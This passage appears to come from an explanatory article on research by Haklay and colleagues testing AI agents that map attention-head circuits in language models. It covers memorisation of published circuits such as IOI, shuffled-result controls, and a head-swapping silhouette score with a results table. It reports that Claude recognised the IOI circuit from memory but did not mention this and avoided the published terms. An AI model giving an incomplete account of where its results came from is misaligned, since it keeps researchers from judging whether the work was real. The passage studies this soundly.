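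Agreement is also a weak test because the answers may be in the training data. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any results, it listed particular heads and their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one for tracking which object is in which box. None of this was obvious from the agent's work, because Claude didn't mention that it recognised IOI and usually avoided the published terms.

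To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy on IOI fell substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memory can't fully explain the agent's performance. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that Claude was using its memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the shuffled results. A circuit published after the model's training would be a cleaner test, although an agent could still guess a simple one.

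Their alternative doesn't need published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. For each pair of heads, they swapped the matrices that decide where a head attends, then separately the matrices that decide what it writes, and averaged the resulting changes in the model's predictions. This gives a distance between the heads. A head's silhouette score is

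$$\frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\, d_{\text{other}})}$$

where $d_{\text{own}}$ is its average distance to the rest of its group and $d_{\text{other}}$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the group fits well, and a negative score means that the head would fit better elsewhere. The table gives the average over all heads. The random groups have the same sizes as the groups the systems produced.

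| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, but on most tasks they fell well short of the published groups. The score mostly rose as agreement with those groups increased, except on IOI in Pythia-160M, where the rank correlation was only 0.03.

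Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. It evaluates the groups but not their descriptions. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable, even if they did different things. The swaps use 40 prompts from the task, so on IOI they may not distinguish a head that detects repetition from one that tracks the giver.
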